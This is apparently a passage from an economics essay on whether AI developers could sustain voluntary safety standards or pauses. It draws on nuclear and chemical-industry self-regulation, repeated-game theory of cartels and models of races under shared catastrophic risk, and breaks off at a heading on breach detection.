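Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. In 2010, its current and former heads described its methods to the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Experts from INPO and other power companies review every reactor about every two years, and chief executives receive the sometimes painful results in person. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay starting them until they had fixed specific problems. It also gives each plant a numerical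 rating, which the industry's collective insurer considers when setting the plant's premium.

Insurance gives nuclear operators a direct interest in the safety of one another's plants. The US nuclear regulator's fact sheet, *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, describes $500 million of private cover for each site and a total pool of more than $16 billion. Under the policy terms in federal regulations (eCFR), operators must pay an extra premium if an accident at any covered reactor causes losses above the ordinary cover. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* counted 26 utilities with reactors. If they had to fill the pool, each would owe roughly $600 million on average.

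NEIL, a mutual insurer that the operators own, can also charge its members ten times their annual premium, according to the trade publication Captive International. The blogger Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of the regulator, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he is right, an operator that lost its INPO membership would lose about as much as the plant is worth.

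The typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor fell from about seven a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. These figures come from INPO's own leaders. Government regulation and experience presumably account for some of the improvement. The commission's co-chair, William Reilly, called INPO a complement to government oversight and "not a substitute" for it.

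AI developers could not copy all of this. A typical plant's electricity output rose by about 44%, so good operation largely paid for itself. Most nuclear utilities of the 1980s also served separate regions, so they lost few customers by teaching each other how to run a plant, whereas AI developers sell to the same customers.

The nuclear and AI industries do resemble each other in one way, since the weakest-link rule applies to both. The oil-spill commission, as quoted by World Nuclear News, wrote that an industry's reputation and perhaps its viability "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". Careful companies therefore have a reason to police careless ones.

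### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

Chemical companies had the same problem with reputation. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and polls found that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a set of environmental codes, and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash observed that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

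*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the programme worked. The association's roughly 180 members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required them to keep reducing waste, but let each company decide by how much. Companies graded their own progress once a year, with no outside check. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for falling short.

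Members did not outperform chemical companies that stayed out. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can join for the reputation and change very little. Membership can even hide careless companies by making them look like careful ones. They contrasted this with INPO, which had twice passed its assessments to the government regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

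They also expected some companies to take part whatever the others did. Du Pont had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it gained from joining even if others got a free ride, which made the industry an example of what Olson called a privileged group. But Du Pont could improve only its own plants, because it had no way to make other companies improve theirs.

Later evidence on accidents is mixed. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) followed 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that taking part in the programme reduced accidents. In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) compared 1,136 facilities before and after the change and found no statistically significant effect on accidents.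 That is a discouraging precedent for the White House accord of September 2026, which is also voluntary and relies on outside auditors.

The programme did seem to help the industry's image. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one company did less harm to the others once the self-regulatory body existed. A joint safety body might give AI developers the same protection, even if it didn't make them any safer. A selective incentive works only if it depends on how a company behaves, but Responsible Care mostly rewarded companies for being members.

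### What could reward restraint in AI

The private rewards available to AI developers could plausibly offset the cost of a common safety standard, but they look too small to offset the cost of a six-month pause, which would be about $4 billion for Anthropic on the earlier estimate.

Developers themselves control one of these rewards, information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also lists Amazon and Meta as members. The Forum supports independent safety research through a fund, and since March 2025 its members have had a voluntary agreement to share information, though few details are public. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to catch Chinese competitors that copy their models by collecting the models' answers,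 according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The by-product theory fits well here because the Forum already does something its members value, so they could attach safety conditions to it.

In principle, members could send these warnings only to companies that keep to a safety standard, although none is known to have suggested it. If the warnings saved a company 2% of its revenue, Anthropic, with revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, would save $340 million a quarter. That would easily pay for a team of evaluators, but two quarters of savings would cover only about a sixth of the cost of the pause.

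The other members would also hesitate to cut anyone off, because a Chinese developer that copied the excluded company's model would compete with all of them. Musk's company, the developer that has been hardest to bring in, was not on Felstead's list of members, so the Forum may have nothing to withhold from it.

Recruits can put pressure on developers by choosing where to work. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. He admits that the effect is stronger when the company setting the example is also the leader. Amodei is not a neutral witness, but the mechanism is plausible, and it needs no agreement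 between companies. Once every lab has embedded evaluators, having them no longer gives any lab an advantage in recruiting, but a lab that dropped them would lose some recruits.

Felstead cites a report that Meta hired a researcher from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million. Very few researchers earn anything like that, but a reputation that saved a lab ten such packages would be worth $2 billion, as much as the one-month pause in the example would cost. But recruits reward only practices they can see and approve of, and many want to work on the most capable models, so a lab that paused alone for six months might lose more people than it attracted.

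Customers would probably reward a safety standard and punish a pause. A business that gives an AI agent access to its systems has good reason to prefer a developer whose agents don't break into other companies, but not one whose models improve more slowly, because it benefits from the lower risk of disaster whichever developer it buys from. Customers whose contracts are as easy to leave as many of Anthropic's could switch developers very quickly for either reason.

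Insurers can reward careful developers only if developers need insurance. Nuclear operators are required by law to carry it and to help pay for one another's accidents, but AI developers have no comparable duty to pay for each other's. If five developers had to share a $16 billion claim equally, each would owe $3.2 billion, whoever caused the accident.

Every developer would then have a strong reason to inspect the other four. It would also have less reason to be careful, because the others would pay four-fifths of the bill for its mistakes. A pool like this would need inspections and higher premiums for companies that did badly in them. Even so, saving on premiums alone would not compensate a developer for a long pause. If cover for $16 billion cost 2% a year, a developer that got it free would save $320 million a year.

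A government can, without anyone else's consent, refuse to buy from developers that don't meet a standard. If serving it cost as little as serving Anthropic's customers does, a government contract worth $1 billion a year would leave a lab about $850 million after those costs, slightly more than each of the five equal labs needed to make its pause worthwhile. But governments also want the most capable models, above all for defence, and may be unwilling to turn away a developer for moving too fast.

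Legislators and regulators could shield companies from antitrust action when they cooperate on safety. Felstead surveys possible rules of this kind, called safe harbours, and notes that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what cooperation the law permits. A safe harbour would make an agreement easier to reach, but it would not give any one developer a private reason to hold back, since a developer that races alone doesn't need the protection.

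A cap on damages for developers that meet a safety standard would be a true selective incentive, and it could be worth billions to a company that expects large claims. According to the NRC fact sheet, Congress capped nuclear operators' liability in 1957, partly to encourage private investment. But a cap reduces what a developer would lose in a disaster, and developers already bear too little of the total loss. Lawmakers would have to be confident that the standard would prevent more harm than the cap would cause.

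## How much patience an agreement needs

Private rewards look too small to compensate developers for a long pause, so an agreement to pause would have to rely on the threat that a breach would start a race. That threat deters only a developer that cares enough about later profits, and the theory of repeated games gives a formula for how much is enough.

### The critical discount factor

Suppose a firm earns C in every period while everyone keeps an agreement. (In earlier sections C stood for a cost.) If the firm breaks the agreement, it earns a higher profit, D, for one period. The others then find out and stop holding back, and from then on it earns only P. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the agreement for good is worth

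C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ),

and breaking it is worth

D + δP / (1 − δ).

Keeping it pays at least as well when

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P).

The fraction on the right is the critical discount factor. It was 1/3 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where D was 4, C was 3 and P was 1, so a developer with a discount factor of 0.9 did better by holding back and one with 0.3 did better by racing. The condition has to hold for every member, so one impatient firm can make an agreement collapse.

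The patience an agreement needs depends largely on how much better joint restraint is than racing. In the worked example on profits, two developers earned 50 each while both paused. Suppose that either could earn 60 for a single period by racing alone. If the market is a fixed prize, a race leaves each with 40, and the critical discount factor is 10/20, or 0.5. If progress enlarges the market but racing carries a 10% risk of ruin, each expects 49.5 from a race, and the critical discount factor rises to 10/10.5, or about 0.95. Without that risk, each earns 55 from a race, and no amount of patience helps because both would prefer the race that is supposed to deter them.

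The threshold also rises if a breach might escape notice. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, worked out the exact condition. If rivals notice a breach with probability ψ, the critical discount factor becomes

(D − C) / [(D − C) + ψ(C − P)].

In the prisoner's dilemma, a 50% chance of detection raises the minimum patience required from 1/3 to 1/2. Dasdan also proved that if a defector can always get at least P, the payoff from mutual defection, no scheme based on public information can sustain full restraint among players less patient than the minimum.

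### What the folk theorem establishes

In 1971 the economist James Friedman showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to the equilibrium of a single round, by threatening to return to that equilibrium for good after a breach. Game theorists call such results folk theorems because the basic idea circulated before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. This extension always holds for two players, but for three or more it requires an extra condition that lets players reward whoever carries out a punishment.

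So restraint is possible among patient developers, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. Racing in every period is also an equilibrium of the same game, since a developer that expects the others to race does best by racing too. There may be many other equilibria, such as a 14-day wait for everyone, a 90-day wait for everyone, or a long wait for the leader and a short one for the rest. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, acknowledges that theory gives little guidance on which equilibrium an industry will reach, or whether it will coordinate at all.

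### How the threshold rises with the number of firms

Economists usually illustrate the formula with two simple markets. In one, n firms sell an identical product at the same cost and split a profit of 100 equally each period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole 100 for one period, and the price war that follows leaves every firm with no profit. C is then 100/n, D is 100 and P is 0, so the critical discount factor is (n − 1)/n.

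In the other market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls in a straight line as total output rises. A cheat can't take everything here, because its rivals' output is already on sale and its own extra output pushes the price down. *OPEC as a cartel*, which applies this model to oil producers, derives the profit from a one-time breach. Putting that profit into the formula gives a critical discount factor of

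(n + 1)² / [(n + 1)² + 4n].

With four firms and a joint profit of 100, each earns 25 by keeping the agreement, 39 by breaking it and 16 once it collapses.

| Number of firms | Critical discount factor, price competition | Critical discount factor, quantity competition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Firms gain less by cheating when they compete on quantity rather than price, but the punishment for cheating is also milder. The milder punishment matters slightly more when there are two firms, so an agreement between them needs slightly more patience than it would under price competition. With three or more firms, the smaller gain from cheating matters more, and the agreement needs less patience.

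AI developers sell similar services, often on contracts that customers can leave quickly, which resembles price competition. But a developer short of chips, as Anthropic was in the third quarter of 2026, could not serve all its rivals' customers at once, which is closer to quantity competition. Both models are about price and output, whereas an AI agreement would restrict improvement, so the numbers are only illustrations.

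### From discount factors to months

A discount factor always refers to a period of some length. Here the natural length is the detection lag, L, the time between a breach and its discovery, because the defector goes on collecting D until the others find out. If r is the yearly interest rate and h is the yearly rate at which the rivalry might end for good, then

δ = e^(−(r + h)L).

The rivalry could end if, for example, a government takes control of the industry or one company wins outright. The table assumes an interest rate of 15%.

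| How long firms expect the rivalry to last | r + h | δ with a three-month lag | δ with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinitely | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Two years on average | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| One year on average | 1.15 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

If developers expect two more years of rivalry and a breach takes six months to discover, the discount factor is 0.72, which is high enough to sustain an agreement among three price-setting firms but not four. A three-month lag raises it to 0.85, which is enough for six firms. Five firms, the number of American frontier developers, would have to discover a breach within about four months. If firms compete on quantity instead, even eight could sustain an agreement with a six-month lag.

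The first row shows that interest rates alone would hardly threaten an agreement. The expected length of the contest matters far more, and people in the industry disagree about it. Dasdan points out that nobody has measured discount factors or detection probabilities for AI development, so these figures can show whether a factor makes an agreement more or less likely to hold, but they can't be used to predict whether a particular agreement would.

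Rivals also need time to respond after they discover a breach. If they find out after three months and then need three more to train a competing model, the defector has had six months of extra profit, and the relevant figure is again 0.72. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how the US government exploited a similar delay by buying vaccines in bulk. Large, infrequent orders gave each supplier more to gain by undercutting the others and made the others wait longer to retaliate. A big training run is somewhat like one of those orders, because developers start them infrequently and a whole generation of models may depend on each one.

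### When everyone knows the last date

A known end date can undo an agreement even among very patient firms. Suppose two developers in the prisoner's dilemma agree to hold back for twelve months, and nothing either does in month twelve can affect what happens afterwards. Each then does better by racing that month. Since both will race in month twelve whatever happens, neither loses anything later by racing in month eleven. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier month, back to the first.

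Fudenberg and Maskin noted that, in both anecdotes and experiments, people sometimes cooperate even when a game has a distant but known end. Several economists had already explained this by players' doubt about each other. If company B thinks company A might be the kind that keeps its word until somebody betrays it, B has a reason to hold back for a while. A then has a reason to protect that reputation, even if it privately plans to race near the end. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that a very small doubt is enough to support cooperation if the game is long. But what happens depends on exactly what the players suspect about each other, so almost any outcome is possible here too.

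The unravelling also depends on the labs facing a prisoner's dilemma. Under the weakest-link rule described earlier, where the least restrained lab alone determines the risk, a lab may prefer to pause as long as all the others do. This is also true in the last month, so there may be no final defection to start the unravelling.

An uncertain end is much less harmful, because it only raises h. Developers should therefore be wary of an agreement that expires on a fixed date, unless they expect to renew it. A capability threshold beyond which the leader would no longer need to fear its rivals might have the same effect as a fixed date, if everyone could see it coming.

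### Booms

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) argues that firms find it hardest to keep to an agreement when demand is highest. In the model, demand varies randomly from period to period, and firms observe it before setting prices. A firm that cheats in a boom gains unusually large sales, but its punishment comes later, when demand will on average be normal. If demand is equally likely to be 50% above or 50% below its average, two firms need a discount factor of 0.6 to resist cheating in booms, compared with 0.5 in a steady market. Three firms need 0.75 instead of 0.67.

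The firms in the model do best by keeping the agreement during a boom but lowering their price until cheating is no longer profitable, which still leaves them part of the extra profit. AI developers could similarly cut an agreed wait from 90 days to 30 when demand surges. That might save the agreement, but it would weaken the limit when competition was most intense.

Rotemberg and Saloner cited price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s as evidence for the theory, along with cement prices, which tended to move against the business cycle. The wider evidence is weaker. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions, though prices moved against the cycle more in high-margin industries than in others.

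Steady growth has the opposite effect to a boom, because it makes future profits large compared with today's. If profits grew by 30% a year, the discount factor of 0.72 would in effect rise to about 0.82, enough to sustain an agreement among five price-setting firms. Ivaldi and colleagues caution that growth also attracts new competitors, which can cancel the benefit. A slowdown in AI would also reduce some of that growth. Much depends on whether developers see the current surge in revenue as one stage of a long expansion or as the moment when businesses choose a supplier they will keep for years.

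### A breach that wins the market for good

In the discussion so far, the defector always ends up in a price war or a race. In AI, though, a developer that raced while others waited might use its new models to build better ones, and its rivals might never catch up. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that drastic innovation makes collusion harder in general, because a firm that expects to pull far ahead has less to gain from future cooperation and its rivals can do less to hurt it.

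Suppose that a breach in the price-setting market has a chance q of winning the whole market permanently, and that otherwise the defector earns nothing after the first period. Keeping the agreement gives a firm 1/n of the joint profit in every period. Breaking it gives the firm all of the profit now and, with probability q, all of it in every later period as well. The firm keeps the agreement only if

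δ ≥ (n − 1) / [n(1 − q)].

With three firms, a 10% chance of a permanent win raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.74, slightly above the discount factor of the firms with a six-month lag. Once q reaches 1/n, which is 20% for five developers, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. An extremely patient firm hardly cares about the first period's gain, so it compares a guaranteed fifth of the market with a one-in-five chance of all of it. Patience usually protects an agreement, but a patient firm also puts a higher value on a permanent monopoly.

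The real limit could be lower still, because the race that followed a failed breach might give the defector a second chance to win. But leads in AI have not lasted so far, partly because followers copy what the leader has learned. This could change if AI systems take over most of the work of improving themselves, since a few months without detection might then be enough to build a lasting lead. Faster detection would cut the profit from a breach and leave less time to build a lead.

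### Firms that are short of money

Financial trouble makes a firm impatient, and some evidence suggests that it breaks up cartels. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or Europe since 1990, which had lasted 8.1 years on average. They checked whether each cartel's financially weakest member earned enough each year to pay the interest on its debts. If it didn't, the cartel was about 3.4 times as likely to collapse that year through cheating, outside competition or a member's decision to confess. A firm close to bankruptcy may not survive long enough to be punished for cheating, and stronger members may prefer to drive it out.

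That estimate rests on few cases, since only about 4% of the yearly observations included such a member. Neither market interest rates nor the number of members had a detectable effect, despite what the formulas predict. By contrast, *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) found that 247 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, but that financial weakness made no significant difference. Most of the members were private companies, so the study had to use the accounts of public companies in the same industries, which may be why it missed the effect of financial weakness. Both samples contain only cartels that the authorities caught. The two studies support the idea that impatience is bad for cartels, but they don't settle how best to measure impatience.

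By this standard OpenAI looks like the member to worry about, since it needs investors to keep covering its losses. Shareholders can't force a company into bankruptcy by demanding interest, as lenders can, but the months before a funding round could still matter much more to OpenAI than the years after. If the need for money raised its yearly interest rate from 15% to 50%, its discount factor over a six-month lag would fall from 0.72 to 0.61. An agreement among three price-setting firms would then fail, even if the other two were as patient as before.

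Anthropic has more room after its share sale, and Google's parent company can fall back on its other businesses.

OpenAI's actions don't fit this account very well. It paused some of its training in August while it was losing money heavily, and it put off a share sale that would have raised cash. Investors may sometimes prefer restraint, particularly if they think an accident could wipe out their stake. Even so, developers would probably be wiser to start an agreement soon after its weakest member has raised money than shortly before.

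## Race models in which a disaster would hit every firm

In an ordinary repeated game, firms punish a breach with a price war or a race that costs them profit. A race between AI developers could also end in a disaster that ruins all of them, including the ones that raced only to punish a defector. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down to a safe pace without a government making them.

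### A race against a safety threshold

In the model, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the leader is above it, there is some chance per unit of time (the hazard) of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard rises with the leader's distance above the threshold, and the firm behind adds nothing to it.

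A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, and each firm immediately sees what the other does.

Suppose that the firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If they pace, they advance at speed g forever and face no danger. With r as the rate at which they discount the future, each unit of current profit is then worth

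1 / [r − g(α − β)].

If they race, their profits grow faster, but they move further and further above the threshold and the hazard keeps rising. Fudenberg and Koh express this changing danger as a single number, the effective hazard. It is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth exactly as much as the real race. If λ stands for the effective hazard, racing is worth

1 / [r − (α − β) + λ].

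Pacing is at least as good as racing when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth both firms give up by advancing at speed g instead of 1.

### Three ranges of danger

A firm gives up more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. When both slow down, each loses some of its own growth but also suffers less from its rival's progress. A firm that slows down alone gets no such relief, so it gives up (1 − g)α. The two amounts define three ranges.

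| Effective hazard | In the example below | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From there up to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

In the lowest range, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. Each firm earns more in a joint race than by pacing, and a firm that starts racing earns at least as much as in a joint race, whatever its rival does. In the highest range, a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if it is certain that its rival will keep racing, because the safe interval is worth more than the lead it loses. It is therefore no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race whatever happens.

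Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2, r = 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9. Joint pacing is worth 0.4 per unit of current profit and joint racing 0.3448, so both firms prefer joint pacing. If a firm at the threshold with a lead of 0.1 slows to speed 1/2 while its rival goes at full speed, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's profit stays constant until then, because its own progress adds exactly as much as its rival's progress subtracts. The value of the slowdown depends on what happens after the rival catches up.

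| The leader's choice | After the rival catches up | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps racing | (The rival never catches up) | 0.3448 |
| Slows down | Both race | 0.3396 |
| Slows down | Both pace | 0.3699 |

A leader that expects its rival to race whatever happens should therefore race too, and one that expects its rival to pace after catching up should slow down. Likewise, a rival that expects the leader to race would lose profit by slowing down, without making anyone safer, because the leader alone determines the danger. Each expectation leads to behaviour that confirms it, so two industries with the same technology, profits and danger could behave in opposite ways.

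A leader that is unsure how its rival would respond could slow down and find out. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a plan of this kind, in which one lab stops its frontier training, moves staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if others do not pause in response. In the example, trying this leaves the leader 0.0052 worse off if the rival keeps racing and 0.0251 better off if the rival paces, so it is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will pace. But the lead in the example is small. If it were three times as large, the rival would take so long to catch up that the leader would do better to keep racing, even if it were sure that the rival would pace afterwards.

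The pacing equilibrium also doesn't lead to restraint from every starting point. Models already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up with them. If the firms are too far ahead of safety, waiting means giving up too much growth and removes the danger too late, so they race. In the example, two evenly matched firms stop being willing to wait when they are about 0.65 above the threshold, where the hazard is about 4.2, far above either cutoff. Developers would therefore find it easier to agree on pacing before their models get far ahead of safety.

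### What makes pacing easier

A more dangerous technology raises the effective hazard and leaves both cutoffs where they are, which favours pacing.

Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, because capabilities pull away from safety more slowly, but it also reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing. The second effect is stronger in the model. If g rises from 1/2 to 3/4 in the example, the effective hazard falls from 0.9 to about 0.54, but the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if the hazard rises only gently with distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

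Patient firms give more weight to the later stages of a race, when the hazard is highest. Cutting r from 3 to 2 in the example raises the effective hazard to about 1.12, which again leaves only pacing. Patience helps here because a patient firm cares more about surviving, not because it cares more about later punishment, as in an ordinary cartel. If the hazard were the same at every distance above the threshold, patience would not change the ranges.

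### Why the threat of a race is enough

In the simplest agreement, both firms pace, and if either stops, both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh proved that, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, firms can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each values it at least as much as mutual racing, now and at every later level of capability. No agreement can leave a firm with less than it would get from mutual racing, because the firm can always start racing. The threat to race forever is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

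The rival responds immediately in this model, so a defector has no time to profit before it is found out, and a developer only has to compare pacing with racing. If developers can hide their progress for a while, they are again tempted to defect.

Cooperating firms might not choose the safest path, though. If a firm's own progress raises its profit faster than discounting and the hazard together reduce it, both firms can earn more by taking turns racing ahead of safety than by pacing. An agreement that maximized the developers' profits could therefore still endanger everyone else.

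### If stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published two months earlier, assumed that a firm that stops developing can never start again. Fudenberg and Koh explained in the August revision that rebuilding teams and infrastructure might cost too much. The danger in this model comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. The firms keep earning profits from what they have already built.

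Permanent stopping helps when the hazard is high. A firm that sees its rival stop for good knows it is now the only source of danger, so it stops too. If profits behave as in the September model and the hazard rises as the technology advances, both firms stop when the hazard reaches α. They never race forever, provided each sees immediately when the other stops.

At lower hazards, neither firm is willing to stop, because stopping is permanent and a firm that has stopped can't punish a rival that carries on. Together they would do best to stop when the hazard reaches α − β. With α = 2 and β = 1, that is a hazard of 1, but they don't stop until it reaches 2.

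The slowdowns of 2026 look more like the September model, since a developer can end them at any time. That gives a rival less reason to trust a pause, but the ability to resume also makes the threat of a race possible.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Both models have only two firms. The argument that firms stop at a hazard of α extends to any number of them, but other models of many-firm races are less encouraging. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that when the number of competitors exceeds a critical level, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. The two-firm models also omit outsiders, who could overtake the leaders during a pause and bring the danger back.

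Both firms also know exactly where the safety threshold is. In reality, nobody does. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could probably make the risk very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If two developers disagreed that much about the threshold, one could accelerate, believing this was still safe, and the other could see a breach and start a race in response.

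In the September model, safety progresses at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic both moved resources from capabilities to safety when they slowed down, which would raise g and make pacing more attractive. Slowing down could also lower g, since some safety research may need the most capable models. The model also assumes that development is free, so pacing saves the firms no money. The savings estimated earlier for Anthropic would make a short slowdown somewhat easier to sustain than the cutoffs imply.

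The most important assumption is that firms count a disaster only as lost profit. Suppose racing would make profits grow by 40% a year and pacing at half speed would make them grow by 20%. Pacing then beats racing only if the effective hazard is at least 20% a year. A 10% chance of disaster over five years is only about 2% a year. Developers growing that fast who cared only about profit would race unless they thought the danger was extreme. Revenue has recently grown even faster, though it can't do so for long.

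Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about what a disaster would do to everyone else. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, gives a simple version of this argument for a single decision to build superintelligent AI or to pause. If the other side pauses, pausing too is the better choice when the probability of doom exceeds

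value of winning / (value of winning + cost of doom).

If disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good, its probability has to exceed 50% for the game to be a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. The threshold falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad. The earlier weakest-link example was also a stag hunt. How much a company's directors care about losses outside the company could therefore matter more than small differences in their estimates of the risk.

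Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion about risk, finding that even an enormous danger doesn't make players wait to deploy AGI. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy. The first to succeed takes practically everything, and a disaster harms both players whoever causes it. A player that waits will still suffer the disaster if its rival deploys a misaligned system, so the harm is the same whether the player deploys or waits and doesn't affect the decision.

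The two results differ because waiting does nothing to stop the rival in Tan's model, whereas a leader that slows down in Fudenberg and Koh's model may persuade its rival to pace. Tan's model better describes the last stage of a winner-take-all race. At present several developers earn money from comparable models, and leads have not lasted, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions about profits look more realistic. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face attack is only weak evidence against this, because the company released Astra soon afterwards.

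### When firms disagree about the danger

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that the firms agree on the hazard. If they don't, each will compare pacing with racing using its own estimate, and both must prefer pacing for it to hold. Suppose that in the earlier example firm A puts the effective hazard at 0.9 and firm B puts it at 0.3. B values a race at 0.435 and pacing at 0.4, so it races. A's threat to race in response doesn't deter B, because B prefers a race. Pacing fails even though the average of their estimates, 0.6, is above the lower cutoff.

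The developer least worried about the danger sets the pace for everyone. If A were more worried and put the hazard at 1.5, it would still gain from slowing down only while it was in the lead. Once B caught up, B's models would determine the danger, and A would lose profit by holding back without making itself any safer.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found a similar problem between states. In their model, each player responds to the danger it perceives, real or not, and has its own threshold for pausing. The frontrunner could pause out of fear while a less worried laggard races to overtake it.

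The heads of the American developers seem to disagree about the risk. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero" and Hassabis that it is probably "non-negligible". Evidence that raised the least worried developer's estimate could do more to make an agreement possible than a harsher punishment would. If B raised its estimate from 0.3 to 0.6, pacing would become possible, though B would still have to expect A to pace too.

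Developers may agree about the danger without knowing that they do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that too. Neither could be certain the other would follow through.

Fudenberg and Koh studied this uncertainty in *Racing to Ruin* by supposing that each firm might be of a type that never stops. They call such a firm irrational, but one that honestly saw no danger would behave in the same way. In their example, stopping together is worth 10 per unit of current profit and racing forever only about 1.2. If a firm takes two units of time on average to notice that its rival has stopped, the outcome depends as follows on how likely each thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

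- **Below about 9%:** both firms race until disaster strikes.
- **Between about 9% and 17%:** willing firms may either stop together or race forever.
- **Above about 17%:** willing firms may still race forever, but this becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50%, the probability is at most about 4%.

These percentages are low because the danger in the example is great. If the danger were smaller, a firm would need more confidence that its rival would also stop before stopping itself. Faster news of a rival's stop can help, because a firm that stops first gets a quicker response, but it can also hurt, because each firm loses less by racing until it sees the other stop.

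## How a breach is detected

A threat to punish a breach works only if somebody notices the breach. George Stigler focused on this problem in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). Firms gain little by cutting prices openly, because their rivals will match the cuts. They cheat through secret discounts instead, so the strength of an agreement depends on how well its members can detect those discounts.

A firm that offers secret discounts has to tell its customers about them. If each customer has a 1% chance of revealing the discount to a rival, a discount to 100 small buyers has a 63% chance of being discovered, compared with 1% for a discount to one large buyer. Stigler therefore expected more cheating where buyers were few and large. He also thought governments helped cartels by opening sealed bids in public, since every losing bidder could see who had undercut it.

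An AI developer can secretly break a pacing agreement without telling any customer, but some of its staff will know. If 100 employees know, and each has a 1% chance of telling someone at a rival, the chance of discovery is about 63%. If AI systems do most of the work and only 20 people need to know, the chance falls to about 18%.

### When bad luck looks like cheating

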